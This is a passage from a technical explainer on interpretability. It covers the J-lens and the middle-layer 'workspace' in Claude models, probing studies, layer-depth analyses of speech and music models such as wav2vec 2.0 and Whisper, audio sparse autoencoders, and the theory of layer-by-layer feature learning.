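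Averaging over many prompts matters because a single prompt may use a concept in an unusual way. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. Most texts that mention spiders don't involve counting legs, so this effect largely disappears in the average, while the model's tendency to say "spider" at some point remains. Later positions matter because a concept may become relevant only later in the text, as "basketball" does after "Jordan". Nanda reports that versions of the lens limited to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests.

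On the same Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears in the J-lens at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25 the top words shift to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens found "spider" only several layers later.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate step, because an activation that contains "spider" is a good basis for predicting "eight".

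The J-lens takes little computation to produce. Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens work well, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* provides ready-made lenses for 36 open models. The main limitation of the J-lens is that it can only show concepts that match a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not show up at all.

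### Intermediate results in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They numbered its layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of these directions. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 directions are active at once. They account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

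The words the lens shows change in character twice:

| Layers | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise |
| About 38 to 92 | Concepts that stay active across several tokens |
| About 92 to 100 | The token the model is about to produce |

Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. So the middle layers represented something that had no effect on the next token.

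To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers measured how strongly the stream points along the lens directions for two of them, swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. If "spider" were the first number in the stream and "ant" the second, the swap would turn (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). Real lens directions overlap, so the calculation has to separate them first.

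Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the concepts "spider" and "ant" inside the model changed its top answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These results could also arise if the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", because swapping the animals would then also swap the answers directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer. Nanda finds this convincing for the Claude models. But when his team repeated the experiments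 on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at, so overlap could still explain the results for those prompts.

A test with rhymes is harder to explain by overlap. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "the morning light", so the swap changed both the planned rhyme and the word before it.

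A language model can use the same concept in different calculations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the same swap of "France" for "China" changes the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency. In a wider test of 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the lens does not capture.

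The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of middle layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed, but translation, summarization and sonnet writing got much worse. The removed directions are therefore necessary for some tasks, but not for most next-token predictions.

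### Readable information that the model does not use

Probes revealed an order in the layers of language models well before the J-lens did. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an early transformer, and found that parts of speech became readable in earlier layers than relations between more distant parts of a text, such as which name a pronoun refers to. This order doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

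Suppose the stream at some layer is (a, b), where b is 1 for Spanish text and 0 for other text. A probe that reads b identifies Spanish perfectly, but if every later layer gives b a weight of 0, changing b has no effect on the output.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a word the lens reads from a model can be part of the calculation in some tasks and have almost no effect in others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named the language as French and changed its author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence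 inserted into the text.

A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in the current line. The lens showed no numbers during this task. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

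In a further experiment, the researchers measured how much of a probe's direction matters. For each hidden intermediate concept, such as China in a question that never names it, they built a probe by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. They ran a similar test on questions that asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it.

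| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Two-step answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of what the probe detected had little effect on the answer. Even the 28% depended largely on the J-space, because later layers could use the remainder to write the concept back into that space. A probe that relied mainly on the remainder might still classify the concept well.

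Shou and Guan guard against a related error by also varying the day of the week in their short stories about jealousy. The day should have no effect on the emotion, so if it seemed to matter as much as a rival's success, their method would be picking up accidents of the data.

Xu and colleagues found little overlap between the main directions of different early layers in Llama-3.1 70B, and much more overlap from the middle layers on. A probe trained on an early layer may therefore fail on a later one, even if that layer still contains the information.

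### Objections to the workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which comes from a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. In this theory, many specialized processes run separately, and the workspace is a small channel that shares selected information with all of them. The comparison predicts that a language model has a distinct middle region with limited capacity that many other parts of the network read from. The researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

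Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited. They call the work a landmark but list several differences between the model and the brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Information also enters the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition. Their first draft objected that Anthropic had not shown ignition in a language model.

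Anthropic's researchers added experiments while the commentary was in progress. In one, they ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings instead of a single country's. As they varied the proportions, the activation changed smoothly in early layers. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a rapid, all-or-none change, though they say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

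They also questioned the capacity of about 25 concepts, since most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. In a second added experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words. At any given moment, only about six of the words it had read appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two appeared in any single layer. Many of the 25 active directions therefore seem to be near-synonyms or parts of the same idea.

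The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that the J-lens finds whatever tends to influence the model's words, so its results will unsurprisingly relate to what the model can report. This is a strong objection to treating the reports as evidence of consciousness, but it is weaker against the experiments on reasoning. The direction for "spider" is defined by the model's tendency to say "spider", and that doesn't guarantee that replacing it with the direction for "ant" will change the answer from "8" to "6".

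Hoel also questions the division into three regions. Gurnee and colleagues set the boundary near layer 92 where the lens starts to show the next token, and they concede that this choice was "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel cites an early analysis of open models from outside Anthropic that found no sharp division into three, although he warns against relying on it too heavily. Gurnee and colleagues report a more gradual transition in some models, and say that sampling only some of the layers makes the transition look sharper than it is. They also don't know whether the first third of the network lacks such concepts or the lens fails to read them. The experiment with mixed countries is evidence that the change near layer 38 is real, because its main measurement did not use the lens.

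Nanda is persuaded that models have what he calls a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, and his team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure of the space's detailed properties, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. So the evidence that the middle layers hold intermediate results is stronger than the evidence for exactly where those layers begin and end.

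### Do later layers compute anything new?

A deeper model could solve problems with more steps if each layer used the results of earlier ones to take another step. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that layers work this way. They intervened on the layers of several pretrained models and concluded that the second half of the layers did not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. The models also did not use more depth for more complex inputs.

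The same study compared models with different numbers of layers by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 10 of a 20-layer model would match layer 20 of a 40-layer model. If the deeper model used its extra layers for additional steps, its first 20 layers might instead resemble the whole shallower model. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

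Experiments that skip or rearrange layers also show how loosely many layers depend on each other. Normally, two layers in a row compute

h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

The second layer receives the first one's output. Running them in parallel gives

h + f₁(h) + f₂(h)

so the second layer no longer has the first one's result. If f₁ works out that 4 + 17 is 21 and f₂ doubles the 21, the parallel version fails. If both layers only add separate details to the stream, it works almost as well as the original. In *Deja Vu* (2023), a study of how to run language models faster, the researchers ran pairs of layers in parallel in models trained to run them in order, and accuracy held up on a series of tasks. They attribute this to how slowly activations change from one layer to the next. The test covers neighbouring layers, so a layer may still need a result from much earlier in the network.

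Skipping layers does more damage, but *Deja Vu* found that leaving out a random quarter of them did not ruin a model. The paper also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 13.45 with one layer in every four dropped and 21.16 with one in every two dropped. The residual stream helps explain this tolerance, since removing a layer takes only one term out of the running sum.

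The effect of removing parts of a model depends on the task and on which parts are removed. Zhang and colleagues removed attention heads from Gemma 3 12B in different orders and tested its reasoning. Accuracy fell most when they started with the heads that combine information, which are most common in the middle layers. It fell moderately when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the heads that mostly preserve information. A model can therefore do many tasks without some of its layers but still need particular middle layers for a problem with several steps.

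Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with later layers mostly refining the representation. After the middle of Llama-3.1 70B, the main directions hardly change, and the later layers gradually adjust the representation to produce an answer. But these layers could still compute new results while the directions stay similar. For example, the numbers 21 and 42 can lie in the same set of directions, and getting from one to the other still takes computation.

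Gurnee and colleagues observed steps of this kind in the last third of a network, with each result depending on the one before. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. With depth scaled from 0 to 100, the J-lens showed 21 as the top word at around layer 71. The next result, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced activations at different depths, the effects on the answer appeared in the same order.

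This contradicts any general rule that the second half of a language model only refines earlier results. Late layers can carry out new steps when a problem requires them, even if most text seldom requires them. This does not overturn Csordás and colleagues' findings for the models they studied, since Opus 4.5 is a different model and this is a single kind of problem.

A model can also avoid the limit on depth by writing down its steps. Once it has produced the token "21", that token becomes part of the input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning than if it had to answer immediately.

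## Sound: from waveforms to words

A sound recording reaches a network as a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. Speech models typically use 16,000 measurements per second, so a half-second word is a list of 8,000 numbers. Shifting the recording by a fraction of a millisecond changes nearly all of these numbers, but a listener hears the same word.

For this reason many systems first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy at each frequency and time. In a common version, a 25-millisecond window moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps. At each position, the program measures the energy in 80 frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each value. One second of sound becomes about 100 columns of 80 numbers, which a network can process much like a picture.

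A neuron can also pick out a frequency directly from the waveform. At 16,000 measurements per second, a 4,000 Hz tone repeats every four measurements, for example as 0, 1, 0, −1. A kernel with the weights (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 on this tone. It gives 0 on constant pressure (1, 1, 1, 1) and on an 8,000 Hz tone (1, −1, 1, −1). A kernel like this is a band-pass filter, because it responds to a band of frequencies and not to those above or below it. As it slides along the 4,000 Hz tone, its outputs are 2, 0, −2, 0, repeating. The average of their absolute values stays at 1, which is roughly what one cell of a spectrogram records.

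### Filters learned from raw audio

Training can produce such filters from a random start. Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, gave a speech recognizer a first layer of random kernels, each covering 256 measurements, and trained the whole network on 960 hours of audiobooks. The kernels became band-pass filters similar to the Gammatone filterbank, a hand-designed set of filters based on human hearing. Neighbouring kernels often ended up with similar frequencies, probably because the next layer's small kernels could only combine adjacent ones. The learned filters had no advantage over a standard spectrogram, though. On the harder test recordings, the recognizer got 5.9% of words wrong with the learned filters and 5.6% with the spectrogram.

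An earlier study, *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016), also found band-pass kernels in a network for environmental sounds. But many learned filters don't pass a single clear band. Some of wav2vec 2.0's first-layer filters respond to several separate bands, according to *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (2023). In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018), some filters in an ordinary convolutional network looked noisy, with no clear band. So "band-pass filter" describes many first-layer neurons in audio networks well, much as "edge detector" does for images, but it doesn't describe all of them.

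### Training on speech without transcripts

Wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from 2020, learns from recordings alone. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into a list of numbers, called a frame, for every 20 milliseconds of audio. A transformer then combines information across frames. It has 12 layers in the Base version and 24 in the Large one.

During training, the program hides stretches of frames from the transformer. For each hidden frame, the transformer's output has to match the correct target better than 100 wrong targets, which come from other hidden frames in the same recording. The targets are codes that another part of the network computes from the output of the convolutional layers. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, write the main part of the loss as

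loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e_c)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, e_c′)/τ) ]

Here x is the transformer's output for the hidden frame, and e_c is the correct target. The sum covers the correct target and all the wrong ones. The similarity sim is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and a smaller τ gives differences in similarity more weight. With τ = 0.1 and two wrong targets, an output equally similar to all three targets has a loss of 1.1, while an output with a similarity of 0.8 to the correct target and 0.3 to each wrong one has a loss of about 0.01.

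Words and phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the three in "cat") are useful for this task, even though the loss isn't defined in terms of them. Knowing which word someone is in the middle of saying narrows down the sound in the gap.

### What each depth of wav2vec 2.0 encodes

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) provided the first detailed map of these layers. For continuous quantities, it used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two lists of numbers across many examples. The method finds a weighted sum of each list so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is a weighted average of these correlations, with a maximum of 1. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the energy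 in some frequency band always equals a − b. The weights (1, −1) then give a perfect correlation, even if neither activation tracks the energy closely on its own.

In the Large models, the similarity to spectrogram values was above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer, so the networks had learned to compute something close to a spectrogram. For phonemes and words, which are categories, Pasad and colleagues grouped the activations into clusters and measured how much information the clusters gave about the labels. For meaning, they again used canonical correlation, this time to compare the activations with GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from text.

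| Property | Strongest layers, Base | Strongest layers, Large (60,000 hours of speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | Similar to phonemes | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

The researchers describe this as a hierarchy from acoustics to phonemes, words and meaning. Acoustics clearly comes first, but in Base, phonemes, words and meaning all peak within about two layers of each other. The evidence for meaning is also modest. On tests of whether two words have similar meanings, the best layer did better than comparisons of spelling or sound, but worse than GloVe.

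A layer that encodes the phonemes of "cat" makes the word easy to identify, even if nothing in the layer represents words. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) controlled for this by subtracting from each activation the average activation for its phoneme. Suppose the vowel has the activation (5, 1) in "cat" and (5, −1) in "hat". The average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a probe can still tell the words apart. In wav2vec 2.0, word probes still reached about 90% accuracy in layers 7 and 8 after this subtraction. When they subtracted averages for sequences of three phonemes instead, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes fell substantially but stayed well above the baselines. These layers therefore contain information about the whole word at each moment within it, but the test doesn't show whether that includes its meaning.

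Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, from scratch and probed every layer during training for pitch as well as phonemes. Pitch in hertz was always most readable in layer 1. Whether a voice was high or low for that particular speaker was slightly more readable in the middle layers. Training improved scores for identifying phonemes far more than scores for finding the boundaries between them. Boundary scores were already 0.65 to 0.68 out of 1 after 100 training updates and reached 0.76 and 0.79 by the end, while identification scores rose from 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0.

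Finer distinctions may not follow the pattern. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) probes for dropped consonants in African American English. On balanced data, the probe's accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 peaked around layers 4 and 5, dropped sharply towards layer 7, and rose again around layers 8 and 9.

### Why the last layers can turn back towards the input

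Pasad and colleagues also compared every transformer layer with the output of the convolutional layers. The similarity fell towards the middle of the network and then rose again, although the last two layers often broke the trend. The training task plausibly explains the rise. Its targets come from the convolutional layers, so the end of the network has to produce something close to the local sound, even if the middle layers used information about words to identify it.

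HuBERT also predicts hidden frames but doesn't turn back in this way. Its training has two rounds. In the first, the targets are clusters of simple acoustic measurements. In the second, a new model starts from random weights and predicts clusters of the first model's layer-6 activations. The 2026 study by Huo and Dunbar gives the accuracy of phoneme probes on the published versions of both models:

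| Layer | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 51% | 46% |
| Transformer layer 1 | 72% | 70% |
| Transformer layer 5 | 83% | 82% |
| Transformer layer 9 | 85% | 86% |
| Transformer layer 12 | 74% | 87% |

The models differ in both their targets and their loss, since HuBERT's loss compares the correct cluster with all the others instead of a sample of wrong answers. In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) compared 11 models and suspected that the source of the targets mattered more than the form of the loss. The representations in a randomly initialized network changed little from layer to layer, so the patterns came from training.

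Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated the two explanations by training HuBERT for two rounds with its own loss and for two rounds with a loss like wav2vec 2.0's. With either loss, the first-round models resembled wav2vec 2.0: their correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its starting level. In the second-round models, the correlation peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9, and most of it remained in the final layer. Training wav2vec 2.0 for as many updates as both rounds combined did not produce the second-round pattern. Tanibata and colleagues found a similar shift for phonemes, where the best layer after 250,000 updates was 5 in a first-round model and 9 in a second-round one. The choice of targets can thus move a feature by several layers in networks of the same design.

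### Whisper and the task of transcription

When wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned, or trained further, to transcribe speech, its upper layers encoded word identity better and no longer became more similar to the input with depth. Pasad and colleagues also tried resetting upper layers to random weights before fine-tuning. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the top three layers of the Base model cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. Those layers had been so specialized for the original task that random weights were a better starting point.

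OpenAI's Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of labelled speech. An encoder processes the spectrogram, and a decoder uses the encoder's final output to write the transcript one token at a time. That output therefore has to be useful for choosing words, not for recovering hidden parts of the audio.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) probed the 32-layer encoder of Whisper large-v3 for the semantic category of spoken words, such as fruit or clothing. The probes distinguished between two categories most accurately in the last layer, at 85.6% on average. In wav2vec 2.0, however, correlation with word meaning was highest in the middle layers. The measures differ, so only the direction of the two trends can be compared.

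Whisper's deep layers also retain information about the speaker. Glazer and colleagues decoded accent best at layer 22 and gender best at layer 25. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that in an older version of Whisper, a probe for speaking style improved from about 51% in the first layer to 83% in the last. In the same layers, a measure of overall similarity between activations showed almost no difference between the styles. A layer can therefore encode a property that a measure of overall similarity misses.

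Glazer and colleagues also passed the output of earlier encoder layers straight to the decoder. Up to about layer 22, the decoder produced mostly empty text or punctuation. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", it produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" from layer 26. Accurate transcripts appeared only in the last two layers. This doesn't show that earlier layers lack the words, because the decoder never learned to read those layers' output.

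In another test, speakers used an unexpected word, such as "lice" in "white lice", where the context suggested "rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of 700 cases. Replacing activations in the encoder with activations from white noise corrected 130 of these errors, which suggests that the encoder contributes expectations about words as well as sounds. But the researchers tried many components, and some corrections may have occurred because the two words had nearly equal scores and a small disturbance was enough to change the output.

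A wider comparison shows how hard it is to separate training from design. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, probed 24 speech encoders, including 17 transformers and 7 Conformers, which add convolutions to each transformer layer. They conclude that design sets the default order of features and that training modifies it. However, 12 of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper. Splitting the transformers by training gives these average depths for the best layer, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end:

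| Property | Whisper (12 models) | Self-supervised transformers (4 models) | Conformers (7 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 34% | 12% | 16% |
| Phoneme | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Accent | 67% | 36% | 35% |

The self-supervised transformers, which learned without transcripts, are closer to the Conformers than to Whisper. This suggests that Whisper's late peaks come from its training. But most of the Conformers learned to transcribe too, and their peaks are early, so transcription alone doesn't determine the order. The phoneme row is less reliable than the others. Roll and colleagues place the phoneme peak of wav2vec 2.0 Large almost at the start of the transformer, while the studies above found it much deeper, and it is unclear which difference in method is responsible.

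### Music

Music models provide another test of whether the order depends on training. In *What Makes a Good Layer?*, Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 music models on 15 tasks, training a small network on each layer for nearly all of the tasks. In the five models that learned by predicting hidden stretches of music, performance on pitch, key and chord tasks peaked at about 30% of the depth. Performance on genre, emotion and similar tasks peaked at about 53%, and beat tracking peaked at about 64%, although a beat may seem simpler than genre to a listener.

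The order was different in models that generate music piece by piece, where pitch and chords shifted towards the deepest layers. In models that learned to match related inputs, such as music and its caption, performance peaked in earlier layers for pitch and near the end for most other tasks. Kanatas and colleagues call these orderings coarse and fragile because they don't predict the best layer for a particular model and task.

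*Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks* (Gautam, 2026) tested whether concepts that can be read from a transformer's activations also affect its output. The transformer was trained only to classify genres. Probes for instruments did best in the middle layers. Adding the direction for "guitar" to later activations made the network more likely to predict "rock-metal", and subtracting it made that prediction less likely. Adding "piano", which isn't tied to one genre, had no consistent effect. The guitar direction from early layers did almost nothing, even though it was more similar to the rock-metal direction there, so a simple overlap between the two directions doesn't explain the result.

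### Extracting features from audio models

There is less evidence about individual features for sound than for images and text. Most of the results above show what a probe can decode from a whole layer, and many of the speech results come from English audiobooks. None of these studies traces a feature through the weights, as researchers did for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT Base and Whisper small. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Some features responded to laughter, sighs or particular phonemes, and two in HuBERT's layer 11 marked the beginning and end of speech.

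The features are only partly reproducible. When the researchers trained a second dictionary on HuBERT from a different random start, about 70% of the features in layer 10 had a close match in it, but only 7% did in layer 1. Between HuBERT and Whisper, about 3% of features matched even in the last layer. The models' different training data and tasks may explain the low overlap between them, but a dictionary also reflects the method that produced it.

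Whisper sometimes transcribes speech that isn't there, and changing the features affected how often it did so. When Aparin and colleagues adjusted 100 features associated with this error, Whisper treated 11% of recordings without speech as speech, down from 37%. Its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the adjustment nearly eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

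Audio features are harder to name automatically than text features. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that models for describing sound are less capable than language models are at summarizing text. Aparin and colleagues used a captioning model to describe the sounds that most activated each feature, then a language model to combine the captions. This method found features for ringing alarms and birdsong, but it labelled a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

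## Why training builds features layer by layer

Gradient descent only lowers a network's loss; it includes no instruction to detect curves, phonemes or the state that contains Dallas. In the speech models, the choice of training targets moved features up or down by several layers, but that doesn't explain why intermediate features form. In theory, a network can fit its training examples while its hidden layers hardly change.

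### The lazy regime and feature learning

A very wide network has so many weights that a tiny change to each can be enough to fit the examples. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The trained network is then very nearly

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ Δwᵢ · ∂f₀(x)/∂wᵢ

Here f₀ is the network at its random starting weights, and Δwᵢ is how much training changes weight i. The slopes ∂f₀(x)/∂wᵢ don't depend on the labels, so they act as fixed features, and training only sets how much each one counts. In feature learning, the hidden weights move far enough to change what the neurons respond to.

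Lazy networks are easier to analyse because fitting them is a linear problem and their predictions are sums over the training examples. But Nichani, Damian and Lee point out in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that real networks outperform their lazy versions, and that a lazy network cannot learn features.

Fixed features also need many examples. Suppose the label depends on the product of two inputs out of 1,000, and nobody knows which two. A method with fixed features has to treat all 499,500 pairs as equally plausible. For a polynomial of degree k in d inputs, such methods need on the order of dᵏ examples, or about a million here. A network that learns features can find the two relevant inputs first and ignore the rest.

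### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Gradient descent changes all the layers at once, which makes it hard to calculate how it finds useful features. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradient descent with a simpler procedure, Neural LoFi, that builds one layer at a time. Let y be the label, shifted so that its average is zero, and z the activations of the previous layer, or the raw input for the first layer.

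1. Form the matrix C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ over the n training examples. The entry in row i and column j is the average of the label times activation i times activation j.
2. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions that C stretches without turning, and keep those with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring the sign. Usually, also keep the direction given by the average of y z.
3. Measure z along the directions kept, multiply the results by random weights, and apply a nonlinear function. The output is the z for the next layer.
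4. Repeat for each layer, then fit a linear readout to the last one.

If v is an eigenvector of length 1, its eigenvalue equals the average of y(v·z)². A large positive eigenvalue means the feature v·z tends to be far from zero when the label is positive, and a large negative one means it tends to be far from zero when the label is negative. The procedure also favours features with larger activations in the previous layer. If two features predict the label equally well but one has activations half as large, its eigenvalue is a quarter as large.

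"Low-degree" refers to the statistics in steps 1 and 2, which involve only single activations and products of two activations.

The connection to gradient descent comes from the first steps of training. When the weights are small, Dandi and colleagues show that each step changes a neuron's incoming weights w by approximately

Δw = η a (c₀ u + c₁ C w)

Here η is the learning rate, u is the average of y z, and a measures how the neuron affects the output through the later layers. The constants c₀ and c₁ depend on the slope and curvature of the nonlinear function at zero. The term C w makes the part of w along each eigenvector grow at a rate proportional to that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If η a c₁ is 0.1, then after 50 steps this term alone would multiply the part along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 by about 117, and the part along one with eigenvalue 0.5 by about 11. Neurons with negative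 a amplify the directions with negative eigenvalues. Each neuron starts with its own random mixture of directions, which the random weights in step 3 imitate.

The proof applies only if training finishes one layer before starting the next and the starting weights are small, with each layer's much smaller than those of the layer below. The nonlinear function must also be smooth, which ReLU is not at zero, and the network must have no skip connections. The proof covers only the early part of each layer's training, when the weights have changed by no more than about their starting size, so it doesn't extend to the growth by a factor of 117.

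### A label that no single input predicts

Take two inputs that are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the label be y = x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | x₁ + x₂ | Absolute value of x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Neither input correlates with the label. When x₁ is 1, the label is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, and the same holds for x₂. No weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the label either.

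The matrix C does contain a signal. Its diagonal entries are the averages of y x₁² and y x₂², which are both 0 because the squares are always 1 and y averages to 0. Its other two entries are the average of y x₁x₂, which is the average of y², or 1. So

C = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and it gives the feature x₁ + x₂, up to scale. This feature doesn't correlate with the label either, but its absolute value does, since |x₁ + x₂| = 1 + y. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights can compute the absolute value, as in the edge detector that worked in both directions. The next layer can then compute the label by adding the two activations and subtracting 1.

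The other eigenvector, (1, −1)/√2, has eigenvalue −1 and works equally well, because |x₁ − x₂| = 1 − y.

With 998 irrelevant inputs added, C would still have, on average, only two nonzero entries, and the same two eigenvectors would stand out. In a finite sample, noise makes the other entries nonzero, and the procedure can find a real feature only if its eigenvalue exceeds that noise. For a related class of targets with normally distributed inputs, Dandi and colleagues show that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find directions that overlap with the right ones. A method with fixed features needs on the order of d² examples to learn a product of two inputs.

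### Animals and vehicles

Dandi and colleagues tested the procedure on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. It consistently made fewer errors than a network whose hidden layers stayed random. With few training images, it matched or beat gradient descent on networks of similar size, both fully connected and convolutional. With more images, it matched only the early stages of gradient descent, which went on to do better.

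The features themselves show a similar pattern. In a four-layer network, the overlap between the features from gradient descent and those from Neural LoFi grew at first, then levelled off or fell. Neural LoFi therefore seems to be a better description of how features first form than of what a network has learned by the end of training.

In the convolutional version, the strongest first-layer filter responded to colour, and the next ones to local contrast and edges. The procedure found these filters directly from C, without backpropagation. The labels may only partly explain these filters, because Olshausen and Field obtained edge-like filters from photographs in 1996 without labels. Deeper in the network, a feature that began as a general edge detector responded only to more specific patterns.

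A test on celebrity portraits shows the effect of the labels more clearly. When the label was "high cheekbones", the pixels that most influenced the selected features concentrated around the cheekbones in deeper layers, and the chin lost its influence. When the label was "smiling", these pixels stayed around the mouth and jaw in every layer.

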